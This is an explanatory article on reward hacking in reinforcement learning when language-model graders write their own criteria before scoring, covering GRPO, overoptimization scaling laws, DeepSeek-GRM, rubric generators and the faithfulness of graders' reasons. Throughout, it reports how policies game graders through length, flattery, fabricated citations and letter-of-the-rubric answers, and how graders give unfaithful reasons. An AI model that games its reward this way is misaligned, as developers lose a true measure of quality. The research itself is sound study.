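# Gaming of AI graders that state their own criteria before scoring

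## Language models as graders in reinforcement learning

An AI grader is a language model that scores another language model's answers or picks the better of two. Researchers also call it a judge, a verifier or a generative reward model. Developers use graders to test finished models and to train new ones. In reinforcement learning, the grader's score serves as the reward, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of answers that score highly.

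Some graders write their own criteria for a good answer before scoring it, instead of receiving them from people or another model. They then criticise the answer against these self-stated criteria and give it a numerical score. Gaming such a grader means raising the score it gives without improving the answer, for example by making a wrong conclusion look carefully justified. Reinforcement learning can produce this behaviour even if the model being trained does not intend to deceive.

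### How a score changes a model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a set of probabilities that reinforcement learning adjusts. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes the language model that produces outputs, the reward model that evaluates them, and the learning strategy that turns evaluations into changes. The model under training, which researchers call the policy, samples several answers to a question, and a program or a grader gives each answer a reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make tokens in the better-scored answers more probable and tokens in the worse-scored ones less probable, and the process repeats with new questions. The policy does not need to see an example of a good answer. Training makes anything that raises the reward more frequent, regardless of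 why it raises the reward.

Most of the experiments on self-stated criteria use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and still used it to train the specialist models that went into *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). GRPO answers a practical question: is a reward of 7 good or bad? That depends on how hard the question is. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network of roughly the policy's own size to predict the reward to expect. GRPO drops the second network and compares each answer with the other answers to the same question. The result is the answer's advantage:

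advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy gives four answers to an arithmetic problem, two right and two wrong, and a rule assigns the rewards 1, 1, 0, 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. In the basic version of GRPO, every token of an answer receives that answer's advantage, including the tokens of a faulty step that happened to lead to the right number. With rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0, the single right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so a rare success counts for more. With rewards of 1, 1, 1, 1, every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group.

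If a grader replaces the rule and scores the four answers 8, 8, 6 and 6 out of 10, the mean is 7, the standard deviation is 1, and the advantages are again +1, +1, −1 and −1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the advantage depends entirely on how an answer compares with its peers, so the overall level of the scores does not affect it. If the grader gave its 8s to two fluent wrong answers and its 6s to two terse correct ones, the update would be just as strong but in the wrong direction, because the formula includes no check for such an error.

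GRPO limits how much a single update can change a token's probability. It also penalises the policy for drifting from a reference copy of itself, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Neither constraint checks whether the reward was deserved. The DeepSeekMath team sampled 64 answers per question and raised the policy's accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, from 46.8 to 51.7 percent. The rewards came from a trained reward model. The team expected that an old reward model might not be good enough to supervise a policy that had since changed, so it also tried a variant that keeps retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers.

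### Tasks with a rule and tasks without one

Developers prefer to grade with a rule when one can determine whether an answer is correct. The team behind the reasoning model *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) had the policy put its final answer to a mathematics problem in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a simple check could verify it. For programming problems, DeepSeek ran the code against test cases. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes such rules as resistant to manipulation. The R1 team used no neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them during large-scale training.

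Many of the tasks people give language models can't be graded by a fixed rule. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, trained models on creative writing and health questions, which have no ground truth to check answers against and are expensive for humans to annotate. Feedback on a student's essay can be accurate but discouraging, or kind but vague, and *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) argues that one yes-or-no rule would give far too coarse a signal. Safe behaviour is also hard to judge by fixed rules. A filter can catch a forbidden word, but the same sentence about drug doses can help a nurse and harm someone in crisis. *Challenges in Ensuring AI Safety in DeepSeek-R1 Models* (2025) argues that R1's rule-based rewards missed harms that depend on context.

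People cannot score answers at the volume that training requires. The DeepSeekMath team had about 144,000 questions, and at 64 answers each, a single pass through them produces about nine million answers. When no rule can score the answers to a task, a developer must therefore use an automatic grader or leave the task out of reinforcement learning.

The border between the two kinds of task is not sharp. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from the Chinese company StepFun, describes a system in which rules check logic, code and instruction following, while a model checks science and mathematics answers, where two correct results may be written quite differently. In StepFun's own comparison, the model-based check beat a plain mathematical checker by 2.0 percent on average. But a grader given a reference answer only has to decide whether two answers agree, while a grader of medical advice usually has to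 decide what a good answer is.

### Kinds of grader

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes graders by what they output. A scalar grader outputs one number and no explanation. Its builders usually take a language model, add a component that produces a number, and train it on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. The standard training rule, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the gap between two scores into the probability that the higher-scored answer is preferred. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a one-point lead gives about 73 percent, and a two-point lead gives about 88 percent.

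A semi-scalar grader produces a written critique and a number. According to Wu, such graders usually have separate components for the two, so the number does not have to be extracted from the text. A generative grader produces only text, and a program extracts the score from it. Liu and colleagues use whole-number scores from 1 to 10. The score comes after the critique in the text, but researchers have to test whether it follows from the critique.

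Graders also differ in how many answers they judge at once. A pointwise grader scores each answer separately, while a pairwise grader chooses between two. Pairwise grading is awkward for GRPO, which needs a score for every answer in the group. StepFun solves this by comparing each answer with a fixed reference answer and converting the grader's confidence into a win rate. It also builds a length penalty into the grader and gives zero reward to answers with fabricated citations or overconfident claims. These additions suggest that a policy would otherwise learn to produce such answers and to make its answers longer.

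Generative graders have a practical advantage because they can write a different assessment each time they score the same answer, whereas a scalar grader always returns the same number. Liu and colleagues run the generative grader up to 32 times and add up the scores, which averages out some bad assessments and gives a finer scale than a single ten-step score.

Many recent systems also give the grader a rubric, which is a list of criteria, often weighted. *Beyond Score Prediction* describes a version in which the grader marks each criterion as satisfied or not, and the weights determine how much each one contributes to the reward. People or a separate model can write the rubric in advance, or the grader can write its own criteria for the question at hand. Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to areas where answers are not simply right or wrong, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026)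 points out that this approach depends heavily on the quality of the model that applies the rubric.

### When the score rises and the quality falls

Every grader's score is a proxy reward, which training uses in place of the true reward, the quality that people want. The algorithm maximises only the proxy, so the true reward rises with it only while the two are correlated. Economists know this problem as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

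Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without improving the true reward, or while lowering it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites a narrower formal definition that requires the true reward to fall. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also counts cases where the true reward only stops rising. It treats a grader's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise, where the biases include favoring long answers and flattery. A policy that writes longer and more flattering answers therefore raises its score through the bias term without improving quality.

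The effect is hard to measure because true quality is hard to observe. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this problem with an artificial setup at OpenAI, in which they treated the score of a scalar reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" score, as true quality. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimised policies against the proxies and measured the gold score at each stage. For some policies they used reinforcement learning with PPO, and for others best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n answers and the proxy selects the one it scores highest.

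The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it at first, reached a peak and then fell. Gao and colleagues call the decline overoptimization, and they found simple formulas for the curve. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, so that d measures how far training has moved the policy. The gain in gold score is then

- for best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)
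- for reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β describes how strongly it hurts later. The best-of-n gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at log d = α/β − 1 and would fall to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance if the formula held that far. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then accurately predicted results up to n = 60,000.

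Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls, rather than levelling off, mainly because optimisation leads the policy to produce answers unlike any in the proxy's training data, where old correlations no longer hold. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy may score length itself, and the policy's answers will keep growing after the extra length has stopped helping. The researchers had seen policies do this in other experiments. Simple random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall. If the true score and the proxy's error were independent and normally distributed with the same spread, selecting on the proxy would still give half the expected improvement.

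Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more data, did better. A KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this finding may depend on their settings. The models came from the older GPT-3 family. The gold score was itself a model's output, so the study does not measure any gap between that score and what people want. It also does not cover policies capable enough to manipulate their grader deliberately, which Gao and colleagues expected might break their formulas.

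A larger follow-up suggests that more data helps only slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and increased the number of labelled comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The best achievable gold score grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of that number, a quantity that rises by only about 40 percent when the data grow 500-fold. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fits almost equally well, so the exact form of the growth is less certain than the fact that it is slow. The practical advice is to let a policy move further from its starting point only as the grader is trained on more comparisons. Aouad and colleagues tested this by selecting and reweighting sampled answers, and left full policy training to later work.

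### What stated criteria might change

The proxies in both studies were scalar graders. According to *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), a grader that states its criteria lets people break down and audit the reward, whereas they have to take a bare number on trust. An explicit demand for accuracy might also stop a policy from winning on length alone. But the same model, with the same blind spots, produces the criteria, the critique and the score. If the grader requires evidence but cannot tell whether it is real, training will reward the appearance of evidence. *RubricArmor* (2026) connects rubric rewards to Gao and colleagues' result, since policies learn to meet the letter of a rubric while overall quality drops. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to the objective, which is to pass the rubric as the training grader applies it. In experiments in 2026,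 answers scored higher while fewer of them were correct.

A grader can also reach the right verdict by bad reasoning. To address this, StepFun added a second model, MetaRM, which cuts the grader's own training reward when a correct preference rests on flawed logic. In short trial runs, the addition improved results by 0.5 to 3 percent on every benchmark. Evaluating a grader that writes down its criteria therefore means finding out both whether it is any harder to game than one that gives only a number and whether the reasons it writes are the ones that produced the score.

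## How a grader states criteria and then scores

In April 2025, Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek described DeepSeek-GRM, a grader that writes criteria for each question before it scores the answers. They call the criteria "principles" and the training method Self-Principled Critique Tuning. The main version has 27 billion parameters and builds on Google's open model Gemma-2. One of their published gradings shows how the written text leads to a score.

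### One grading from start to finish

The task is to write a JavaScript function that lists the terms of a number sequence. The two answers differ in only one line. The second answer is correct, but the first adds a stray variable in that line and so produces 11 for a term that should be 8.

The grader receives the question, both answers and a standing prompt. The prompt contains four general criteria (instruction adherence, usefulness, level of detail and relevance) and describes how to award points for each. The grader must then add criteria specific to the question, give each one a weight, analyse the answers, and put a whole-number score for each answer in a box. The grader therefore writes only some of the criteria it uses. The general criteria are also fairly lenient about mistakes. Under usefulness, an answer with factual errors but the right overall direction earns 6 to 8 points out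 of 10.

In one run on the JavaScript question, the grader wrote four criteria: correct calculation of the sequence (weight 40 percent), code structure and readability (30), edge cases (20) and efficiency (10). In its critique, it identified the stray variable in one answer and judged the other answer correct. It gave the correct answer 9 and the faulty one 5, and a program read the two numbers from the box.

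The grader writes the weights and later writes a score, but no program calculates the score from the weights and the marks for each criterion, so the score may not follow from them. In another run on the same question, the grader gave the faulty answer 8, 6, 8 and 8 on the four general criteria and a final score of 7, without marking it on any of the weighted criteria it had written.

In symbols, the steps are:

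- criteria: p₁, …, pₘ ~ p_θ(x, y₁, …, yₙ)
- critique: C ~ r_θ(x, y₁, …, yₙ, p₁, …, pₘ)
- scores: S₁, …, Sₙ = f(C)

Here x is the question, y₁ to yₙ are the n answers, and p₁ to pₘ are the m criteria. The sign ~ means that the model samples the text, so another run can produce different criteria. The function p_θ generates the criteria, and r_θ generates the critique C, which ends with the scores. Both functions share the parameters θ because the same model does both jobs. The program f extracts the scores S₁ to Sₙ, one for each answer. The answers appear in the first formula, so the grader has already read them when it writes the criteria.

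### Self-written and filtered criteria

Before training their grader, Liu and colleagues tested whether writing criteria helps an ordinary language model pick the better of two answers. They used two sets of answer pairs, Chat Hard and IFEval. One answer in each pair is labelled as better, so guessing would be right half the time. Chat Hard contains difficult chat questions, and IFEval tests whether answers follow explicit instructions.

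The researchers compared grading without added criteria, with criteria the model wrote itself, and with filtered criteria. For the filtered criteria, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o write criteria and score the answers four times for each question, then kept only the criteria that led to the labelled verdict. The table gives verdict accuracy in percent.

| Grader and criteria | Chat Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
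| GPT-4o, none added | 76.1 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o, self-written | 75.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o, filtered | 77.8 | 57.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B, none added | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| Gemma-2-27B, self-written | 64.0 | 55.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B, filtered | 68.0 | 57.3 |

GPT-4o gained nothing from its own criteria. Gemma gained almost five points on Chat Hard but nothing on IFEval. Filtered criteria helped both models on both sets. GPT-4o had written the filtered criteria, so Gemma's gain also reflects help from a stronger model.

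The filter needs the correct label for every question, which a grader in ordinary use does not have. GPT-4o had also seen both answers when it wrote the criteria, so the surviving criteria may partly reveal which answer had the better label. The test still suggests that a grader's verdict accuracy depends on its criteria, and that an untrained model does not reliably write useful ones.

Training appears to improve the criteria themselves. With criteria written by the finished DeepSeek-GRM, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 78.1 percent on Chat Hard and 58.3 percent on IFEval, slightly above its results with the filtered set.

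### Training the grader

Training starts with filtered fine-tuning, which teaches Gemma to produce gradings in the right form. A larger model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote three gradings for each question. The researchers threw out gradings that didn't give the best answer the highest score. They also dropped questions on which all three gradings were right, because those were too easy to teach much. Gemma was then trained to imitate about 186,000 remaining gradings, mixed with about 1.07 million ordinary instruction examples.

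On some questions, the larger model rarely reached the right verdict in three attempts. The researchers therefore added an optional hint that told the model which answer was best before it wrote its grading. They kept the hinted gradings that agreed with the label, but noticed that the model sometimes took shortcuts in the critiques, especially on reasoning tasks. A model that already knows the best answer can write a plausible critique without checking the answers, and filtering by verdict alone won't remove that critique.

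Because of these shortcuts, Liu and colleagues added reinforcement learning, in which the grader has to reach its verdicts without a hint. They used GRPO, with the grader itself as the policy. For each question, the grader writes four gradings. Each grading earns +1 if it scores the labelled best answer strictly higher than every other answer, and −1 otherwise, including for a tie. The order of the remaining answers does not matter, and neither does the margin, so scores of 9 and 5 earn the same reward as scores of 6 and 5. For a question with only one answer, the score has to match a correct-or-incorrect label.

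When a grading succeeds, GRPO makes all of it more probable, including any criteria that had nothing to do with the success. The reward does not depend on the critique, so it is unclear how this training affects the quality of the reasons. The researchers also gave no reward for correct format. They relied on a strong KL penalty instead, because the grader's performance collapsed on parts of some benchmarks when the penalty was weaker.

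The grader's average score across the main benchmarks was 68.8 percent after fine-tuning and 69.9 percent after reinforcement learning. A version that did not generate criteria averaged 67.5 percent. Writing criteria thus added 2.4 points to the trained grader's average, more than the 1.1 points that reinforcement learning added after fine-tuning.

### Adding up several gradings

With k gradings of the same answers, the summed score is:

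total for answer i = Sᵢ₁ + Sᵢ₂ + … + Sᵢₖ

The grader writes new criteria in each run, and the researchers shuffle the answers between runs so that a preference for whichever comes first does not always favor the same answer. In the JavaScript example, one of three runs gave both answers 8 because the grader wrongly found a mistake in the correct line. The other two runs favored the correct answer by 9 to 5 and 10 to 7, so it still won by a total of 27 to 20.

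Average accuracy across the benchmarks rose from 67.9 percent with one sampled grading to 70.6 percent with eight and 71.0 percent with 32. Part of that gain just offsets the randomness of sampling. A single grading reached 69.9 percent when the grader always chose its most probable next token, so 32 samples improved on that by 1.1 points.

The researchers also trained a second grader, the meta reward model, to filter the gradings. It takes the question, the answers, the criteria and the critique, and outputs one number that estimates whether the grading is correct. Only the half with the highest estimates counts towards the total. In the JavaScript example, the tied grading received −15.8, while the two correct ones received 1.3 and 1.7. With 32 samples, this filter raised accuracy to 72.8 percent. Using only the top-rated grading out of 32 gave 71.5 percent, slightly better than adding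 up all 32.

The training labels for the meta reward model recorded only whether each verdict matched the known answer, so it may have learned to recognise bad reasoning or any other feature that tends to accompany a wrong verdict. It is also a scalar grader, so the best-performing version of this readable grader depends on a component that gives no reasons for its estimates.

### Who writes the criteria, and what they have seen

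DeepSeek-GRM writes most of its criteria itself, and it has the answers when it does so. In other designs, people or a separate model write the criteria, and some designs withhold the answers until the criteria are finished.

In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) let people set the grader's criteria. They wrote 200 principles by hand, covering content, structure, tone, logic and style, and trained a grader to apply whichever principle it receives along with the question and the answers. A customer-service chatbot may need short answers where a research assistant needs detailed ones, and a developer can switch between the two by rewriting the principle. Yu and colleagues object to DeepSeek's approach because different rankings of the same answers can be reasonable under different criteria, and a grader that picks its own criteria chooses among those rankings without human input.

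A separate rubric generator is cheaper than human writers and can still tailor the criteria to each question. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a large collection of rubrics to train one. To create each rubric, they gave a language model a question, several answers and labels showing which answers were preferred, and asked it to explain the difference. The rubrics contain hard rules, which come directly from the question, and principles, which describe general qualities such as sound reasoning. The same model then judged the answers using the rubric, and the researchers discarded the rubric if the judgment did not match the preference label.

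The generator trained on this collection writes a rubric from the question alone. A second model, the judge, then receives the question, the rubric and two answers, and chooses one. Both models started from Qwen-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. In one test, the question asked for a vivid description of a character in fewer than two paragraphs. Two other graders chose the longer answer, which broke the limit. The generator had listed the limit as a hard rule, so the judge chose the shorter answer. The pair, which the OpenRubrics team calls Rubric-RM, averaged 70.1 percent across ten benchmark scores. Qwen-3-8B without this further training averaged 57.7 percent when it wrote the rubrics and judged the answers.

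Rubric-RM's generator learned by imitating existing rubrics. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, instead rewarded the generator according to how well its rubrics worked. Their system, Rubric-ARM, also hides the answers from the generator. After a period of imitation, it repeats two steps:

- Keep the generator fixed and train the judge with GRPO. The judge earns a reward for choosing the preferred answer, and another for following a format in which it explains each criterion before deciding.
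- Keep the judge fixed and train the generator with GRPO. A rubric earns a reward of 1 if the judge chooses the preferred answer when using it, and 0 otherwise.

Training starts with the judge because a generator that is still trying out very different rubrics produces noisy updates. Xu and colleagues support this order with a mathematical argument about the variance of the updates, under assumptions about their size early in training.

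Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8 percent on the same ten scores, 4.7 points more than Rubric-RM with the same base model. Scores on single benchmarks are less reliable than these averages. The untrained Qwen-3-8B baseline averaged 57.7 percent in one paper and 58.9 percent in the other, but on one instruction-following test it scored 8.1 percent in the first and 21.9 percent in the second.

Hiding the answers prevents the writer from tailoring the criteria to an answer it already prefers. It also allows one rubric to serve for every answer to a question, so all the answers in a GRPO group are held to the same standard. However, criteria written in advance may miss an unexpected flaw or strength. DeepSeek-GRM can adapt its criteria to the answers, but if it scores them in separate runs, it may hold each to a different standard. Scoring all of them in one run avoids this, and in a test of helpfulness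 with several answers per question, it was about as accurate as comparing them in pairs (62.3 against 62.1 percent). Benchmark accuracy cannot show whether criteria written with the answers in view merely rationalise a choice the model has already made.

### Why the score comes last

Each token that a language model writes can depend only on the text before it, so written reasons can influence the score only if they come first, and even then they may not. If the score comes first, the model writes the reasons with the score already in its context.

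Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports a small test of this effect. A grader rated the code quality of 54 software directories from 1 to 5, and Wahi measured how often its score exactly matched a reference score. He revised the grader's instructions and reran it over six rounds.

| Round | Change to the instructions | Exact matches (%) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (starting version) | 46.30 | 0.67 |
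| 2 | Stricter definitions of the scores | 44.44 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum scores for code with memory leaks | 46.30 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Added steps for checking the reasoning | 44.44 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum scores for another type of leak | 42.59 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale moved before the score | 51.85 | 0.57 |

None of the changes in rounds 2 to 5 raised exact agreement above the starting level. Moving the rationale before the score, with the rubric unchanged, raised exact agreement by 9.3 points over round 5. Wahi argues that a grader can ignore an instruction about what to value, or follow it only partly, but has to write its reasons before the score when the output format requires that order.

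This result rests on small numbers. The 9.3-point gain over round 5 is five more directories, 28 instead of 23. Round 5 is the right comparison for isolating the effect of the order, because the rubric stayed the same, but it was also the worst round. The gain over the starting version was 5.6 points, or three directories. Wahi ran each version once. He says repeating an unchanged test usually moved the result by no more than one case, but he did not measure the variation properly.

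The reference scores have weaknesses too. Senior engineers scored only 15 of the directories, and a model adjusted to match their scores labelled the other 39, so most of the measured agreement is with another language model. The final instructions matched 80 percent of the human scores on a set of 15 directories used for tuning, but only 52 percent on the full set. All the models came from one family, and Wahi could not release the system for others to test. The finding fits with how language models generate text, and putting the reasons first takes almost no extra effort, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

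### The case for graders with stated criteria

A written grading helps a person find the cause of a wrong score. In the tied JavaScript run, a programmer can see that the critique objected to a correct line of code. Written criteria are also easier to change. A developer who wants shorter answers can edit a principle in RewardAnything or a general criterion in DeepSeek-GRM's prompt, whereas a scalar grader usually needs new preference data and more training.

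Extra sampling also helps these graders more than it helps some alternatives. For comparison, Liu and colleagues built a semi-scalar grader from the same base model. Taking eight samples raised its average accuracy by only 0.3 points, compared with 2.7 for DeepSeek-GRM. The semi-scalar grader's critiques varied widely between runs, but its scores hardly changed. On one benchmark, the 27-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM with 32 samples matched a 671-billion-parameter version (88.5 versus 88.4 percent). The larger version had only been fine-tuned, so the comparison does not show that sampling can fully replace a larger model.

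There is some evidence that policies benefit too. OpenRubrics used Rubric-RM to choose the better answer in each pair and trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on those choices. The policy's score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, rose from 77.3 to 79.5 percent. Because the preferences were collected before training, the policy had less opportunity to discover and exploit the grader's mistakes than it would in reinforcement learning, where the grader scores every new answer. OpenRubrics left reinforcement learning to later work.

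The approach is slower than scalar grading because the grader writes a page of text for each score. Running eight samples in parallel adds little waiting time but takes eight times the computation. Liu and colleagues name this inefficiency as an obstacle to using such graders in large-scale reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek-GRM has a more serious weakness in telling correct answers from incorrect ones. On a benchmark of questions with checkable answers, it chose the correct answer 59.8 percent of the time, while a scalar grader built from the same base model did so 66.7 percent of the time. On the programming questions in that benchmark, DeepSeek-GRM scored 50.1 percent, no better than guessing, and the scalar grader scored 68.8 percent. But on a different benchmark, of helpfulness and harmlessness, the scalar grader scored 57.9 percent and DeepSeek-GRM scored 69.0 percent. With the correct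 answer available for comparison, DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy on the checkable questions rose to 91.6 percent.

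## Convincing reasons, correct verdicts and true reasons

Most benchmarks for graders count only correct verdicts. Someone who reads a grader's criteria and critique in order to trust its score needs to know more than that. A graded judgement has three separate properties:

- The reasons are good if a human expert would give them for the same answers.
- The verdict is correct if it matches the true label or the choice of human experts.
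- The reasons are faithful if they are the ones that produced the verdict.

A teacher might mark an essay down because of its handwriting and then write a fair comment about its weak argument. The mark may be right, but the comment is not faithful because it doesn't give the real reason for the mark.

### Four hard cases

A grader can reach the right verdict for irrelevant reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) gives an example with two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The grader wrote that both answers were factually correct and chose the first for its better structure. The human expert also chose the first, but because the second contained historical mistakes. The grader's reasons were poor, but they may have been faithful, meaning that it really did choose based on structure.

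Sound criteria can also lead to a wrong verdict. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from a second team at Alibaba, describes a user who claimed that a "Geoffrey Hurd" had admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. One answer corrected the name to Geoffrey Howe and speculated that Howe may have called himself "mesmerized". The other said that no sources supported the claim. The experts preferred the second answer because the first had no evidence for the remark. DeepSeek-R1, the grader, preferred the first and praised it for clearing up the name. It is reasonable to check whether an answer corrects a user's mistake, but the grader overlooked the unsupported claim next to the correction.

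In a third case, the verdict does not follow from the critique. Wang and colleagues accidentally produced such a grader when they rewarded it only for giving the experts' reasons, not for its verdicts. It began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. Even an excellent critique can't explain the verdict in such a case.

Hidden influences are hardest to detect when a grader gives good reasons and the right verdict but bases its choice on something it never mentions. It might pick the longer answer because it is longer and then list that answer's real merits. An expert would find nothing wrong with the stated reasons. Detecting the influence takes a causal test, in which researchers change the reasons or the suspected influence and check whether the verdict changes.

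| Case | Good reasons? | Correct verdict? | Faithful reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, irrelevant reasons | No | Yes | Unknown |
| Sound criteria, wrong verdict | Criteria yes, critique usually no | No | Unknown |
| Verdict contradicts the critique | Possibly | Either | No |
| Right verdict, good reasons, unstated basis | Yes | Yes | No |

### Comparing a grader's reasons with an expert's

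Wang, Liu and colleagues measure the first property with a score they call rationale consistency. They took 1,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which human experts compare two answers and explain their choice. The comparisons were spread evenly over general conversation, code, science and multilingual tasks, and the researchers had GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points. They kept comparisons with three to seven points, with an average of 4.37.

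The grader lists its own reasons, most important first, before it gives its verdict. Another language model then compares the two lists and gives each pair of reasons a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the grader made the expert's point in full. Each of the grader's reasons can count towards only one of the expert's, so a single broad complaint can't earn credit for several specific ones. For one comparison, the total is

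S = the largest possible sum of sᵢⱼ over all one-to-one matchings

where sᵢⱼ is the score for the expert's reason i and the grader's reason j. Over N comparisons,

rationale consistency = (1/N) × (S₁/n₁ + S₂/n₂ + … + S_N/n_N)

where nₖ is the number of expert reasons in comparison k. The result is the average share of the experts' reasons that the grader recovers.

In one comparison, a user asked for advertisements for "Tips", with the idea of playing a game in advance to relieve stress and a "count limit 100". The experts preferred answer B and made four points:

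- Answer A leaves out the product name.
- Answer A uses hashtags, which do not suit an advertisement.
- Answer A goes over 100 characters.
- Answer B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

OpenAI's models o3 and o3-mini both chose B, so a benchmark that checked only verdicts would give both full marks. o3's reasons included the missing name, the broken limit and B's missing idea, so it recovered three of the four points and scored 75 percent. The smaller o3-mini gave B credit for its emoji, its clearly labelled options and a heading that described the ads as under 100 characters, without checking their length. It recovered none of the four points and scored 0 percent.

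Partial credit is possible. In a comparison of two stories, Gemini 2.0 Flash mentioned that one story had a dragon named after an existing character, but did not explain that this would confuse readers. It earned 0.25 on one of three points, for an overall score of 8.3 percent.

Of the 19 models Wang and colleagues tested, the best recovered only about 40 percent of the experts' reasons. The gap between o3 and o3-mini held across the whole dataset. Their verdict accuracy was similar, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50 percent lower. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash differed in the same direction. Using a different model to match the reasons barely changed the scores, and the ranking of graders stayed similar on a separate set of creative-writing comparisons with different annotators (a rank correlation of 0.85).

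The researchers call a right verdict for the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", but in most writing on AI safety that term means a model that pretends during training to have the goals its developers want, so that it can pursue its own goals later. Nothing in this evidence shows intent, because the experiment compares lists of reasons and does not test what the grader knows or is trying to achieve. If neatly labelled answers are often the better ones, a grader can choose well by looking at labels, without hiding anything.

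A grader with good reasons can still get a low score, because the experts' list can be incomplete. The instructions for splitting the explanations keep only criticisms, so praise for the better answer is lost. They also drop remarks that conflict with each other. In the Thatcher comparison, the instructions removed an expert's remark that an answer had correctly named Geoffrey Howe, and DeepSeek-R1 received no credit for a similar point. The researchers also discarded 143 of the 350 creative-writing comparisons because the annotators disagreed, so the test leaves out many of the cases where good reasons are most open to dispute.

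Even the advertisement example depends on how one reads the request. The experts took "count limit 100" to mean characters. If the user meant words, answer A complied, because its four advertisements together have about 65 words. The score only measures how many expert reasons the grader recovers, so adding two false reasons to three good ones does not lower it.

A high score does not show that the reasons are faithful either. A grader that has learned what experts usually write could choose an answer on some other basis and still list the experts' reasons. Conversely, if o3-mini really chose B for its emoji and labels, its reasons were entirely faithful despite scoring 0 percent.

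### How often a right verdict comes with a flawed critique

Wang, Wang and colleagues, who developed the RM-NLHF training method, measured how often graders pick the right answer with a flawed critique. They also used HelpSteer3, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each grader's critique with a human expert's, counting it as flawed if the two had too little in common. The rates were 26.10 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.62 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.24 percent for a 7-billion-parameter grader from the RM-R1 family.

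These are most likely percentages of correct verdicts, although the paper is inconsistent about this. It defines the rate as the probability of a flawed critique given a correct verdict. Its introduction says that 20 to 30 percent of correct verdicts come with flawed critiques, which is too low for two of the three graders. Multiplying each grader's rate by its verdict accuracy on HelpSteer3 gives the share of all verdicts that are correct but have flawed critiques, and those shares do fall between 20 and 30 percent. The introduction therefore probably mixes up the two denominators.

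| Grader | Verdict accuracy (%) | Flawed critiques among correct verdicts (%) | Correct verdicts with flawed critiques among all verdicts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.1 | 26.1 | 21.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.4 | 33.6 | 27.0 |
| RM-R1, 7B | 65.0 | 44.2 | 28.8 |

The rates depend on how well Gemini 2.5 Pro recognises flawed critiques. The RM-NLHF team checked this on 49 critiques it had labelled by hand. When Gemini compared a critique's main arguments with those of a human critique, it agreed with the labels on 45. Without the human critique, it agreed on 36, and the much cheaper GPT-4o-mini agreed on 13. Four errors in 49 are enough to shift a rate of 26 percent noticeably. Gemini 2.5 Pro also assessed its own critiques in this test, and it had the lowest rate of the three.

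The same team found that models almost never reached the right answer through invalid reasoning on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The team attributes this to the number of possible answers. A faulty calculation could produce any of countless numbers, so it will rarely produce the right one, whereas a grader that guesses between two answers will be right half the time.

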